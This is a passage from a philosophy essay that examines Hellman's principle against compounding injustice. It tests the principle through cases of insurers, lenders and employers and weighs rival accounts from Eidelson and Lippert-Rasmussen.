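Another way around the non-identity problem is to treat the group as the victim. Black residents of Odessa's city lost housing wealth together, and their community persists regardless of which individuals are born into it. David Heyd argues in *Group (Non) Identity and Historical Justice* (2024) that the problem also arises for groups. Some groups, most notably African Americans, came into being through the wrongs for which they now claim compensation. Others existed before the wrongs, but their understanding of themselves has changed so much that today's members don't belong to the group as it was then.

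Heyd's objection is much stronger against claims about slavery than against a claim about Odessa's mortgage. Banks in 1955 did not create Black Americans as a group, and seventy years is a short time for a community to become a different one. But a lender can't infer from a loss to the group that Nicole shares in it. And if turning down any member makes the group's position worse, the lender has the same reason to hesitate before rejecting a recent immigrant whose family redlining never affected, so the principle would no longer be about the person applying.

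Lambrecht prefers to say that a past act can wrong people living now even if it doesn't harm them. In one version of this view, the philosopher Rahul Kumar argues that slavery treated Black people as a type of person with inferior status and so wronged every later member of the type. A bank that refused customers because they were Black arguably wronged Nicole in this way forty years before her birth. On this view, we can call her a victim without comparing her life to another, but we haven't shown that her thin file is an effect of the wrong, or that the lender worsens any harm from it. Lambrecht's account avoids the non-identity problem because it doesn't need these links.

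### Whether old wrongs expire

Jeremy Waldron argues that changed circumstances can *supersede* an injustice, so that it no longer calls for correction. In his best-known example, one group wrongly starts using another's waterhole. After an ecological catastrophe, justice requires the two groups to share the waterhole, so the newcomers' use of it becomes just. Waldron applies this argument to land that settlers took from Indigenous peoples and on which later generations have built their lives.

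Waldron's argument is persuasive about the house Odessa wanted, because another family bought it and evicting their grandchildren would be a new wrong. But Caleb Harrison argues in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution* that changed circumstances can end a claim to the return of the thing itself without ending a claim to other forms of amends. Patton adds in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron shows only that unjust holdings *may* become just in limited circumstances, and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that supersession may also be partial, or may lapse if circumstances change back.

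Nicole wants a loan from a lender that owes her family nothing, rather than the house or amends, so ending those claims wouldn't by itself remove the lender's reason to hesitate. Supersession would remove it only if her own disadvantage had become fair. For example, if a crash had wiped out the gains of everyone who bought on that street, she might now have at least what justice entitles her to, and the lender would have little injustice left to extend.

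### What the lender would have to believe

If the principle protects only people who have themselves suffered injustice, Nicole's lender must believe that somebody wronged *her*. The wrong could be direct discrimination against her, or the failure of someone who still owed her family compensation to pay it during her lifetime. The lender must also believe that this wrong helped to make her file thin, that she would probably have qualified without it, and that nothing since has made her disadvantage fair. Like Aliyah's employer, the lender doesn't have to be certain of any of this, but every doubtful step weakens the reason.

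If the wider definition is right, a lender could believe much less. It would compare Nicole as she is with Nicole holding an ordinary credit file, without asking what would have happened if the bank had lent to Odessa. It would have to believe only that the refusal in 1955 explains the thin file, and that extending a wrong's effects counts against an action even when the burden falls on someone other than the original victim. Suppose another applicant has an equally thin file because a flood destroyed her grandmother's house. On this account, nobody wronged either applicant, but the lender must still believe that it has a reason to hesitate over Nicole that it doesn't have over the other applicant.

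## The case for a distinct reason, and how much it weighs

Nicole's lender turns down two applicants with equally thin files, and both lose the chance to buy a house. To show that it has an extra reason to hesitate over Nicole, one has to do more than point out that refusals hurt people. Hellman argues for such a reason mainly through the case of Amy, whose life insurer wants to charge her more because she is a victim of domestic abuse. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

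1. Someone has suffered an injustice, and the actor had no part in it.
2. The actor now decides whether the harm spreads. One of its options would add to the harm, and another would not.
3. If the actor takes the injustice, or one of its immediate effects, as its reason for choosing the harmful option, it involves itself in the injustice.
4. An actor that involves itself in an injustice and adds to its harm bears some responsibility for the added harm, as an extension of that injustice.
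5. The fact that an action would extend an injustice in this way is a moral reason against it, over and above the ordinary reason against causing harm.

The insurer therefore has a reason, beyond the cost to Amy, not to charge her more for having been abused.

The first two premises are mostly factual. Hellman supports the third partly with a judgement about one case, that of Aliyah's employer. Part of the fourth is hard to deny, because anyone who knowingly imposes a burden is responsible for it. The disputed part of the fourth is the phrase "as an extension of that injustice".

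The fifth premise depends on intuition. Suppose another woman has the same risk of dying as Amy, but because of an inherited heart condition, and the insurer would charge both the same extra amount. The cost to each is equal, so anyone who accepts the premise must think the insurer has a further reason to spare Amy. Hellman writes of an intuition "which I hope the reader shares" that the source of Amy's risk should give the insurer pause. Nobody wronged the other woman, so any reason to spare her would need a different argument.

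Most moral arguments rely somewhere on judgements about cases, but Amy's case is difficult to judge from because several things in it might trouble us at once: she is already badly off, the insurer profits, and the wrong is especially ugly. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that some of the appeal of the duty not to compound injustice comes from a different duty. Hellman invites readers to consult their own intuitions, and Eidelson agrees but adds that they should also consult their judgements about general principles. Someone uneasy about the insurer should then ask whether it is plausible, in the abstract, that acting on an effect of a wrong is worse than knowingly aggravating the wrong for some unrelated reason.

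### The paper mill

The court decision that Hellman drew on in 2017 concerned promotions at a paper mill in Bogalusa, Louisiana. Until 1964 the owner, Crown Zellerbach, reserved some job ladders for white workers and others for Black workers. With very few exceptions, the lowest white job paid more than the highest Black one. In 1966 the company merged the ladders, mostly by attaching the Black ones to the bottom of the white ones. It continued to promote whoever had spent longest in the job just below the vacancy. A Black worker with twenty years at the mill could therefore lose a promotion to a white worker with three, because the company had kept him out of the job where those years would have counted.

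In *Local 189, United Papermakers and Paperworkers v. United States* (1969), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, concluded that such a worker "suffers anew for his employer's previous bias". It upheld an order to count total years at the mill instead whenever a Black worker hired before the merger was competing for a job. The order let white workers keep the jobs they already held, and the company could still refuse to promote anyone who couldn't do the work.

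Hellman's principle goes well beyond the decision. Crown Zellerbach had itself discriminated against these workers, so the first premise of Hellman's argument doesn't hold for the company, and we can explain what it owed them without a new principle. The Fifth Circuit's rule referred to employers and unions that had discriminated in the past. The court also considered applicants more like Aliyah, those who couldn't type because their segregated schools had denied them the skill. It said an employer could still require its secretaries to type, even if the requirement kept Black applicants out.

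The court's explanation gives Hellman some support. The court said that secretaries have to be able to type, whereas the mill could run safely and efficiently without the old promotion rule. It did not excuse the employer on the ground that the schools were to blame. The company's own expert witness had conceded that other systems would work. This is what we would expect if compounding injustice always counts against an action but can be outweighed by strong enough considerations. Hellman reads the "business necessity" test in discrimination law similarly, as a way to filter out policies that compound injustice without a good enough reason.

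The decision later lost much of its legal force. *Teamsters v. United States* (1977) concerned a trucking company that had excluded Black and Hispanic drivers from its better-paid long-distance routes, and whose drivers lost their seniority if they moved to those routes. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the seniority system preserved the effects of earlier discrimination and would ordinarily seem to violate the Civil Rights Act, but held that it fell under the Act's exemption for genuine seniority systems. Since the Court was interpreting a statute, its ruling doesn't settle whether the company had a moral reason to change the system.

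### Data from Nazi experiments

Medical ethics offers an analogy for the third premise, that someone who acts on a wrong can become involved in it. Nazi doctors immersed prisoners in freezing water and recorded what happened to them. Lynn Gillam recounts on an Oxford ethics blog that in the late 1980s the American researcher Robert Pozos thought these data were critical to finding better ways to revive people rescued from cold water. The *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected his proposal to publish them openly. The US Environmental Protection Agency decided against using data from Nazi experiments with phosgene gas, though the data could have helped save people accidentally exposed to the gas.

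Gillam notes that nobody can harm the dead prisoners any further. If there is still a reason not to use the data, relying on the results of a wrong can matter even when it makes the victims no worse off. The insurer's conduct looks worse because it uses Amy's abuse against Amy herself.

But surgeons transplant organs from murder victims, and hardly anyone thinks this involves them in the murder. One difference is that the Nazi doctors ran their experiments to get data, so a researcher who uses the data helps their project succeed, while murderers don't kill to supply hospitals. In this respect Amy's case is like the transplant, since her abuser didn't hurt her to raise her premiums. Another difference is that the organ donor or the family agreed to the transplant, while the prisoners agreed to nothing. In this respect Amy is more like the prisoners. The analogy with the Nazi data therefore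 helps Hellman less if the first difference explains our unease about using the data, and it may. It is safer for a defender to put more weight on the fact that the insurer leaves the victim worse off, which neither the researcher nor the surgeon does.

### A reason that can lose

If compounding an injustice were always wrong, the results would be intolerable. Someone whose abusive partner was once abused would have to stay, because leaving over behaviour that the earlier abuse probably helped to cause would add to the harm the partner has already suffered. For Hellman, the danger is a decisive reason to leave, but the partner's history is still a reason to consider, for example, giving the partner time to seek help.

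Some people will find even this too generous. They may think that having once been a victim gives a violent partner no claim to extra consideration, so there is nothing for the danger to outweigh. This view and Hellman's both permit leaving, but they differ about smaller choices. If two ways of leaving are equally safe, Hellman's principle gives a reason to choose the one that is gentler on the partner, because the partner was once a victim. But ordinary compassion is also a reason to choose it. The example therefore illustrates well how a reason can be outweighed, but gives a sceptic little evidence that this reason exists.

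Hellman calls the claim "relatively modest" and says the reason has "significant moral force". Hellman thinks it is strong enough in Amy's case that the insurer should not charge her more, but reaches no such verdict about Aliyah or Darnell. Whether Aliyah's employer should hire her depends on the kind of job and the likely effects of choosing someone less qualified, which could be serious in an air traffic control tower but trivial in a bookshop.

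Hellman concedes that the reason may make a difference only "at the margins". It might help only applicants whose skills are just below those of their competitors, or borrowers who just miss the standard for a loan. Hellman gives two grounds for thinking the principle would still be important.

The first is that the principle explains why many people think employers, lenders and admissions officers should favour slightly less qualified applicants from historically disadvantaged groups. The explanation is imperfect, because people who hold this view usually have group membership in mind, whereas the principle protects only applicants whose own disadvantage comes from injustice. It would not help the wealthy recent immigrant in Eidelson's example, but it would help a white applicant from Aliyah's school.

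The second ground is that it matters morally to recognise a reason even when other reasons override it. The draft adds little to this, but the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of Hellman's talk shows how it could matter in practice. Unlike someone who sees no reason against a decision, someone who regards it as regrettable but justified has a motive to look for an alternative, for example by searching for predictive traits that past injustice hasn't influenced.

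The concession may also be less damaging than it sounds. A weak reason is enough to settle a choice between two options that are otherwise about equally good, and such choices may be common when a decision-maker can select from many possible criteria. The paper mill, for example, had a workable alternative to its promotion rule. A marginal change can also affect many people when a large organisation makes many decisions. If a recruitment firm screens a million applications a year and 1 per cent fall just short, such a change could affect up to ten thousand applicants.

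### The insurer that acts alone

An insurer that follows Hellman's advice by charging victims of abuse average rates will lose money on them, possibly a lot. It could recover the loss by charging all its customers slightly more, but some of them would then move to cheaper rivals.

Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers, including 2,000 victims of abuse, each of whom costs it £150 a year more than other customers do. Spreading that cost over everyone adds only £3 to each premium, but rivals that still charge victims more can offer everyone else a lower price. If 2,000 victims switch to this insurer from its rivals, and 2,000 customers who aren't victims leave, the added charge rises to £6. The higher price gives more people a reason to leave, while the rivals have lost some of their most expensive customers.

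Hellman agrees that going bankrupt would be too great a sacrifice to ask of an insurer, but replies that a law may have to forbid all insurers from basing prices on whether a customer has suffered abuse. Insurers could then do the right thing without being undercut by competitors. Hellman's draft cites Emily Wilson's 2015 count of forty-two US states that had banned at least some kinds of insurance discrimination against victims of domestic violence.

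Something similar happened at the paper mill. Before the courts changed the promotion rule, a federal agency had proposed a compromise that would give Black workers some credit for their total years at the mill. Crown Zellerbach accepted, but the white workers' union voted to strike if the company went ahead. If the company backed out, it stood to lose its federal contracts. The government sued to prevent the strike, and a judge granted an injunction the next day. The company could then adopt a fairer rule without facing a strike.

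This reply deals with competition, but under the law all policyholders, including those who are poor or have suffered other injustices, still share the cost of insuring victims of abuse. A few pounds each is probably a fair price for sparing victims a large extra charge. That might change if the group were much bigger or the cost per person much higher.

A law like this is also easiest to write when the decision-maker uses the injustice itself, as Amy's insurer does. Legislators can name a history of abuse and forbid insurers to consider it. They would find it much harder to list every ordinary fact about a person that might be an effect of injustice, and if they banned the use of all such facts, lenders and employers would have little information on which to base their decisions.

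Until there is a law, the lone insurer has as strong a reason as ever not to charge Amy more, but its own survival is one reason to charge her more. It could reasonably do so while campaigning for a ban, although an insurer with comfortable profits has less of an excuse than one close to failing.

### A formula for the weight

A simple formula can make the parts of this weighing explicit. It is only an illustration, and Hellman doesn't propose it:

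weight = λ × q × h

Here *q* is the probability that the person's disadvantage stems from injustice, which is often hard to estimate. *h* is the harm the action would add, minus any benefit to the same person, such as avoiding a loan they couldn't repay. λ (lambda) is the weight given to compounding. If λ is 0, compounding an injustice adds nothing to the ordinary reason against causing harm. If λ is 1, harm that certainly compounds an injustice counts twice, once as harm and once as compounding.

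Suppose that rejecting Aliyah would do her 10 units of harm, on whatever scale one uses to compare reasons. The employer thinks it 80 per cent likely that her poor skills stem from injustice, and it sets λ at 0.5. The compounding reason then has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4, in addition to the 10 for the harm itself. Compounding changes the decision only if the employer's reasons for rejecting her add up to between 10 and 14. Below 10, the harm alone outweighs them, and above 14, they outweigh the harm and the compounding reason combined.

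That narrow range expresses Hellman's concession about the margins in numbers. If λ were 3, the range would run from 10 to 34, and the principle would decide many more cases. Hellman's verdicts require only that λ be high enough for the reason to outweigh the insurer's case for charging Amy more, and low enough for the danger from an abusive partner to outweigh the reason.

The formula omits several things that may matter. It has no term for how closely the actor is involved, so if *q* and *h* are the same, an insurer that uses the abuse itself and an employer that uses a distant effect of bad schooling have equally weighty reasons. It also leaves out how grave the original wrong was, since *h* measures only the new harm. Finally, it treats injustice as either the source of a disadvantage or not, although discrimination may account for only a fifth of someone's low income. One could count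 only a fifth of the harm in that case, but in practice no one knows the fraction.

Multiplying the terms is a substantive choice, because it makes the reason shrink in proportion to the harm and disappear when there is none. This agrees with Hellman's requirement that the action make things worse for the victim. Someone who thinks using the Nazi data is wrong even though the prisoners can no longer be harmed must believe in a reason that this formula can't represent.

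The formula also doesn't justify setting λ above zero. A critic can set it at zero and still believe that harm to Amy counts for more than the same harm to a luckier customer, because Amy is already worse off.

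## Whether concern for the worse off explains the cases

Amy is already badly off, and charging her more for insurance makes her worse off. Many people would object to this even if nobody had ever wronged her. Several of Hellman's critics therefore accept that the insurer has a reason not to charge her more, but they attribute it to more familiar moral concerns. If those concerns explain all the cases, λ in the formula above is zero, and compounding an injustice is no worse than doing the same harm to someone equally badly off whom nobody has wronged.

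We can test this explanation by comparing cases that differ in only one respect. Amy and the customer with an inherited heart condition face the same risk of death, but only Amy has lived with violence. Someone who cares nothing about the cause of that risk could therefore still want the insurer to spare Amy first, because her life has gone worse. To make the comparison fair, suppose the heart patient has suffered just as much, from constant pain and the fear of not waking up. Anyone who thinks the insurer still has an additional reason to spare Amy agrees with Hellman. Other people will now see a smaller difference between the two customers, or none, and they need another explanation of what troubled them about the insurer.

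### Prioritarian regard

Eidelson's explanation is that when our actions affect other people, we should prefer not to make things worse for those who are already worse off than others, at least if they don't deserve to be. He calls this concern *prioritarian regard*, after prioritarianism, the view that a gain or loss matters more the worse off the person affected is. Victims of abuse are worse off through no fault of their own, so it is hard to justify burdening them for the benefit of other customers or the insurer.

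Prioritarian regard doesn't depend on what the actor takes as a reason, on whether the person's troubles began with a wrong or with bad luck, or on whether the new burden results from the old one. Suppose the insurer adds £150 to Amy's premium because of the abuse and another £150 because her grandparents died young. Prioritarian regard counts equally against both charges, since each takes the same amount from her, but the anti-compounding principle counts only against the charge for the abuse.

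In the earlier formula, Hellman's view gives extra weight of λ × q × h, where q is the probability that the disadvantage stems from injustice and h is the added harm. Prioritarian regard would replace λ × q with p, a number that rises with how badly off the person is. Suppose a higher premium does 10 units of harm, λ is 0.5, and p is 0.5 for anyone as badly off as Amy. Each view then adds 5 units in Amy's case, where q is 1. For the heart patient, q is 0, so Hellman's view adds nothing, but prioritarian regard still adds 5. If both views are correct, the extra weight for Amy is 10. Since victims of injustice tend to be badly off, q and p are usually high for the same people, and ordinary examples can't show which one explains our reaction.

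The two principles are easier to tell apart when the victim isn't badly off. Celia is a rich surgeon with many friends and work she loves. Her former husband abused her, and there is still a higher than normal risk that he will kill her. Prioritarian regard gives the insurer little reason to spare Celia a higher premium, because she is better off than most of its customers. The anti-compounding principle applies to her as it does to Amy, although a higher premium would harm her less. Making Celia pay for what her former husband did seems at least somewhat objectionable, despite her wealth. If it is, prioritarian regard isn't the whole explanation.

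Eidelson doesn't claim that prioritarian regard, or concern for the worse off, explains the cases, and he gives it only a modest part in justifying discrimination law, partly because it has no clear connection to race, sex or any other social group. In *Reed v. Reed*, the US Supreme Court struck down an Idaho law that preferred men to women as administrators of dead people's estates. Hellman explains the decision as a ruling against compounding injustice, because society had already denied women the relevant skills by steering them away from business and finance. Eidelson points out that a rule preferring people with a high-school diploma would also burden those who are worse off. Prioritarian regard therefore can't explain why the law should forbid preferences based on sex but allow those based on a diploma.

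An employer that cared only about the worst off might also have better ways to help them. Avoiding tests that exclude disadvantaged applicants costs money, and it helps applicants with borderline qualifications, who are seldom the people in greatest need. The employer could keep its test, reject Aliyah and give the savings to the homeless. That might be an improvement by the standard of prioritarian regard, but it would do nothing for Aliyah. If she would still have a complaint, it must rest on more than the general importance of helping the worst off. Eidelson instead finds the main justification for discrimination law in the harms of patterned inequality, meaning inequality that follows race, gender or another socially salient identity.

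### Harming people who are already unjustly worse off

Lippert-Rasmussen proposes a duty closer to Hellman's. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he argues that people's intuitions about these cases are better evidence for a duty not to further harm people who are already unjustly worse off than for Hellman's duty. His duty depends on the injustice, but not on the actor's reasons or the link between the injustice and the new harm.

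Suppose Aliyah applies for two jobs that she wants equally. A bookshop rejects her because she can't do the arithmetic her school failed to teach her, and a radio station rejects her because listeners wouldn't like her voice. Lippert-Rasmussen's duty counts equally against both rejections, but the anti-compounding principle counts only against the bookshop's. Hellman's view seems to fit this pair better. Aliyah could reasonably mention her school to the bookshop, but it is hard to see what her school has to do with the radio station. But someone who thinks the station should also make allowances for a person who has had so few chances will prefer Lippert-Rasmussen's view.

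Lippert-Rasmussen allows that his duty may need to be combined with a second duty not to implicate ourselves in injustice. The second duty could explain why the bookshop has more reason to hesitate than the radio station, but adding it brings his position close to Hellman's. The remaining difference is that Hellman's principle applies only when an actor both worsens the harm of an injustice and becomes involved in it, whereas either is enough if the duties are separate.

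The entrepreneur who opens beside a robbed shop because the rent is low isn't involved in the robbery, but he does harm someone who is unjustly worse off. The two duties therefore give him a reason to hesitate that Hellman's principle doesn't. Few people would think he has much reason to hesitate, if any. The two duties better explain the case of the researcher who wants to use data from the Nazi freezing experiments. Hellman's principle doesn't apply to the dead prisoners, but the researcher might still be implicated in what the doctors did.

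The scope of Lippert-Rasmussen's main duty depends on what "unjustly worse off" means. Knight (2013) notes in *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* that some theories hold that an injustice can arise without anyone having acted wrongly. *Luck egalitarianism*, for example, holds that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of risks they didn't choose to take. If this view is right, the duty protects the heart patient as well as Amy, and it differs little from prioritarian regard. The duty also covers Celia, who is better off than most people, if what matters is that she is worse off than she would have been without the abuse.

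Lippert-Rasmussen also thinks that Hellman's duty gets some of its appeal illegitimately from what he calls the *proportionality duty*. Holm and Lippert-Rasmussen (2023), in *Discrimination, Fairness, and the Use of Algorithms*, describe this as a duty not to disproportionately disadvantage a group that is already unjustly disadvantaged. They apply it to COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for American courts. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks that when it is wrong for such a program to compound injustices to Black Americans, this is because using the program either is disrespectful or breaches this duty.

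The proportionality duty concerns how a group fares, whereas Hellman's principle concerns what happened to a particular person. The minimum height for prison guards in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* compounds no injustice, but the proportionality duty counts against it because it excluded far more women than men, and women are an unjustly disadvantaged group. An employer can also compound the injustice to Aliyah without disproportionately disadvantaging her group. It might reject her for her poor skills but, because it also values other qualities, hire people from underfunded schools at the same rate as everyone else.

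"Disproportionally" could mean that the group bears a larger burden than other groups do, or a larger burden than the purpose of the decision justifies. On the second reading, an accurate test with an important purpose might satisfy the duty even if members of the group fail the test far more often than others do.

### Disrespect and acceptance

In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen raises three objections to Hellman's principle. In the one he considers most important, he argues that people can compound an injustice without disrespecting anyone, and that when this is wrong, the proportionality duty fully explains why. If disrespect explains the other wrongful cases, we don't need to appeal to compounding to explain why any of the cases are wrong.

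An employer doesn't seem to disrespect Aliyah if it tells her frankly why it is rejecting her and points her to a free arithmetic course. If its decision is still troubling, Lippert-Rasmussen would ask how heavily its hiring burdens people from schools like hers. But an employer that hires such people at the same rate as everyone else passes this test and may still reject Aliyah for what her school failed to teach her. Hellman would say that the employer has some reason not to reject her. Lippert-Rasmussen can reply that it has done enough. That reply isn't absurd, though it may not comfort Aliyah that the employer hired others from schools like hers.

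Eidelson develops a related explanation from an argument by the legal scholar Patrick Shin. Shin was defending laws that forbid employers to use race or sex to predict job performance. He argues that even when the prediction is accurate, an employer who relies on it exploits the unjust conditions that make it accurate. Eidelson sets aside prioritarian regard and the effects on patterned inequality, and argues that exploiting these conditions is still wrong because people who make use of an injustice seem comfortable with it. The insurer, for example, seems to treat Amy's abuse as tolerable by reducing it to one more actuarial variable.

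Eidelson acknowledges that an insurer can condemn abuse and still notice that it raises the risk of death. But he thinks people may reasonably take higher premiums for victims as a sign of acceptance, especially if victims already have reason to suspect that those in power don't take domestic abuse seriously. An insurer that could foresee this reaction and charges victims more anyway gives them more reason for that suspicion.

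Eidelson then tries to show that the unease comes from this apparent acceptance, not from compounding. He feels as uneasy about rejecting the wealthy recent immigrant because of a racial generalisation as he does about the insurer's decision, although the immigrant has suffered little racial injustice. He infers that the unease can't depend on whether a decision adds to the harm of an earlier injustice. In both cases, though, the decision-maker uses an unjust pattern.

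The prisoner who took the personality test and the company that opens wherever there is unmet demand are meant to show the opposite pattern, in which the harm of an injustice grows but nobody exploits the injustice. The state's test and the company's policy would be just as useful to them in a world without child abuse or robbery. In Eidelson's view, the state owes this prisoner exactly what it owes others who are equally badly off, are equally responsible for their situation and pose equal risks.

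The immigrant's case is less conclusive than it looks, because the employer judges the candidate by race and Amy's insurer does not. Hellman thinks that explicit classification by race or sex often demeans people, which is a separate wrong from compounding injustice. She can therefore explain the unease about the immigrant without giving up her principle. A cleaner test would leave race out. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records that a customer has suffered abuse, and the insurer charges her more as a result. If using an unjust pattern were the whole problem, her case should trouble us as much as Amy's. It seems more like an ordinary error, which suggests that it matters whether the customer really is a victim. Eidelson could answer that prioritarian regard explains the difference, since Amy is worse off than this customer.

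The acceptance account also has difficulty explaining what is wrong with decisions that nobody understands. A machine-learning model might raise Amy's premium because of her hospital visits and frequent moves, without anyone at the insurer realising that the model has in effect detected abuse. The insurer can hardly express acceptance of abuse it doesn't know about, yet Amy pays just as much. Someone who objects as strongly to this insurer as to the original one can't be objecting to what it expresses.

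Eidelson accepts that what an action expresses also depends partly on convention. People could come to think that any employer who selects on merit condones the injustices that left some applicants less qualified. Selecting on merit would then come to express that attitude, and Hellman's objection would become sound by what Eidelson calls "a kind of bootstrapping". He doubts that this would be a good convention to adopt. It might encourage employers to change their criteria, but at least at first it would attribute to them an attitude they don't have.

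The table shows how four of the views apply to the cases. "Yes" means that the view gives some reason against the action, though other reasons may outweigh it.

| Action | Anti-compounding principle | Prioritarian regard | Duty not to harm the unjustly worse off | Objection to seeming to accept injustice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer charges Amy more because of abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
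| Insurer charges an equally badly off heart patient more | No | Yes | Only if bad luck can be unjust | No |
| Insurer charges Celia, who is rich, more because of abuse | Yes | Little | Depends on whom she is compared with | Yes |
| Employer rejects Aliyah for her poor skills | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| State refuses release because of a personality test that reflects childhood abuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
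| Employer rejects a wealthy immigrant because of a racial generalisation | No | Little | No | Yes |
| Company opens near a robbed shop to meet unmet demand | Yes | Little | Yes | No |
| Entrepreneur opens near a robbed shop because the rent is low | No | Little | Yes | No |

Amy's case is the only one in which all four views give a reason against the action. That makes it a persuasive example of something the insurer shouldn't do, but it is little help in deciding which view explains why.

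### Injustice and bad luck

Hellman and Eidelson disagree about people whose troubles did not result from wrongdoing. Brett, the parole applicant whose father and brother are in prison, may be one such person. Hellman leaves open whether there is also a reason not to compound misfortunes like his.

This concession could undermine the role of injustice in her principle. For injustice itself to matter, compounding it must count for more than compounding a misfortune. If the two counted equally, it would make no difference whether anyone had wronged Amy, and hers would be a principle against extending any undeserved disadvantage. It would still differ from prioritarian regard, because it would apply only when the new burden resulted from the old one.

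Brett's case can't show whether concern for the worse off explains the cases. People may object simply because it is unfair to hold a man's relatives against him. His family's history may also be partly due to unjust policing or unjust poverty, in which case it isn't pure misfortune. And Brett committed a crime himself, so bad luck isn't the only reason he is in prison.

A variation on the personality test case makes a better comparison. Suppose the state can release one more prisoner, and two men have the same score and are equally dangerous. One was abused as a child. The other had meningitis, which affected his personality in the same way and made his childhood equally miserable. Hellman's principle favours releasing the man who was abused, whereas Eidelson's view gives the state no reason to prefer either man.

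Philosophers have argued over much the same comparison in a debate about people who innocently benefit from injustice. Knight discusses an example from Butt in which four people live on an island, and each needs 200 kg of a crop a year to survive. A works hard and has 700 kg. D tries to divert water from B and C to his own land but miscalculates, and the water flows to B instead. B's crop rises to 400 kg, while C and D are left with nothing. D kills himself, and C will die without help. A has the most to spare, but Butt thinks B has a special responsibility to C because B benefited from the wrong that ruined C.

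Knight replies that luck egalitarianism also implies that B should help. Neither B nor C caused the change in their fortunes, so B has had good luck and C bad luck. To separate the two views, Knight imagines someone called Unfortunate, who is as badly off as the victim but only because of a natural lack of talent. On Butt's view, the beneficiary has a special duty to help the victim but no such duty to Unfortunate. Luck egalitarians think helping one is as important as helping the other, and Knight suggests that this may be more plausible.

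*Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström 2017) considers the reply that the victim should come first because it is worse to suffer a wrong than to have bad luck. A defender of Hellman might say the same about Amy and the heart patient. But if being wronged makes Amy's life go worse, then she is worse off than the heart patient after all, and prioritarian concern already favours her. To support a distinct principle, the defender must say that the wrong matters even when the two women are equally badly off.

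Duus-Otterström has a different objection to the reply. Even if victims have stronger claims than unlucky people, this can't explain why a beneficiary should help the victim of one particular wrong before the victim of another. Hellman's principle doesn't face this problem in the same form, because the insurer is deciding whether to put a new burden on Amy, not which victim to help.

Duus-Otterström's own solution relies partly on the wrongdoer's plans. Ada steals $100 from Bob and gives it to Clare, who knows nothing of the theft, while someone else robs David of the same amount. If Clare should give up the money, should it go to Bob or to David? Suppose Ada wanted to humble Bob by enriching Clare, the person he likes least. Clare then has a special reason to give the money to Bob, because only this defeats Ada's plan. Duus-Otterström treats this as a matter of *corrective justice*, which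 concerns righting wrongs, not how well off people are overall.

The argument might give Nicole's lender a reason to hesitate before refusing her that it doesn't have with the applicant whose grandmother lost her house in a flood. If the bank that refused Odessa wanted to keep Black families from owning homes, then refusing Nicole advances that plan, whereas nobody planned the flood. But this explanation would cover only some of Hellman's cases. Amy's abuser probably gave no thought to insurance, and the officials who underfunded Aliyah's school may only have wanted to spend the money elsewhere. The explanation also doesn't require the lender to act on an effect of the wrong, since turning Nicole down for an unrelated reason would serve the old bank's purpose just as well.

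Lippert-Rasmussen rejects the duty not to benefit innocently from injustice. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, he argues that the four best explanations of this duty would also give victims a duty not to refuse repayment from the beneficiaries, and nobody thinks victims have that duty. Aarhus University adds that innocent beneficiaries may still have to pay more towards, for example, the costs of climate change, because they are typically better off than the victims. Against Hellman, he similarly replaces a duty based on how a disadvantage arose with one based on who is unjustly worse off. But the argument about repayment doesn't apply to the anti-compounding principle, because that principle limits what the insurer may do to Amy without implying that she has to accept anything.

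### Where the dispute rests on intuition

Hellman replied to Eidelson in *Personal Responsibility in an Unjust World* (2021). As Eidelson reports the reply, Hellman maintains that every action that meets her definition of compounding involves a wrong, regardless of what the action expresses. So she still sees a wrong in using the personality test result against the prisoner, even if the state expresses no acceptance of child abuse by using the test and makes no use of the abuse itself. She suggests that her and Eidelson's intuitions may simply "lead in different directions" here, and she invites readers to examine their own.

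Eidelson also asks readers to consult their judgements about general principles, which probably favours his side. It is easy to accept in the abstract that we should avoid making life harder for people who are already badly off. Hellman's principle depends more on particular cases, and several of the cases that seem to support it have other explanations.

A variant of Celia's case tests Eidelson's explanations better. In it, her insurer condemns domestic abuse in public, pays for shelters and campaigns for a law to stop all insurers from charging victims more. It charges Celia more only because it would otherwise go bankrupt. Nobody could reasonably think that this insurer accepts what her husband did, and Celia isn't badly off. If charging her more is still regrettable in a way that charging an equally rich heart patient more would not be, then neither prioritarian regard nor apparent acceptance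 explains why. Lippert-Rasmussen could still point out that the charge falls entirely on victims of abuse, who are an unjustly disadvantaged group even if Celia is doing well.

Many people will probably feel a little regret about Celia's bill. That is consistent with both Hellman's concession that the reason may matter only at the margins and the critics' suspicion that, once we set aside everything else wrong with the insurer's decision, too little remains to support a principle. Hellman's argument can't show that someone who feels no regret is mistaken, because it relies on the intuition that person lacks.

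The choice of view affects what a decision-maker needs to find out. If Nicole's lender has money for only one more loan, prioritarian regard requires it to compare how badly off she and the flood victim's granddaughter are now. To apply Hellman's principle, the lender also has to find out why each of them has a thin credit file.

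## Whether the present pattern of inequality is what matters

Hellman's principle and concern for the worse off both focus on the person whom a lender or employer turns down. Eidelson thinks the main objection to accurate selection is what many such decisions together do to society. In his view, inequality patterned by race or gender does special damage, and choosing people on merit predictably reproduces that inequality. By merit he means whatever attributes serve the purpose of the job or benefit, so he can grant that employers measure merit well.

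### Why a pattern does extra damage

Imagine two countries with the same number of poor people, who are equally poor. In one, poverty is unrelated to race, and in the other, most poor people are Black. Eidelson argues that the racial pattern makes the second country worse, and he draws on other scholars for three mechanisms by which it does so.

A stereotype can be self-confirming. Employers who can't tell whether a particular applicant has trained for a job notice that Black applicants have, on average, trained less often, and they use race as a guide. Young Black people learn that employers will doubt them even if they train, so fewer of them do, and the employers' belief becomes more accurate. This can happen even if no employer dislikes Black people or makes a statistical mistake.

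Misfortune also spreads between people who live close together. Americans live and form networks largely within racial groups, and someone who is out of work has no employer to recommend a neighbour to. When many households in a district lack work, the damage is greater than the sum of their separate losses. Where legal work is scarce, people have stronger incentives to steal or sell drugs. Institutions adapt to the people who usually fill them, which makes it harder for anyone else to get in.

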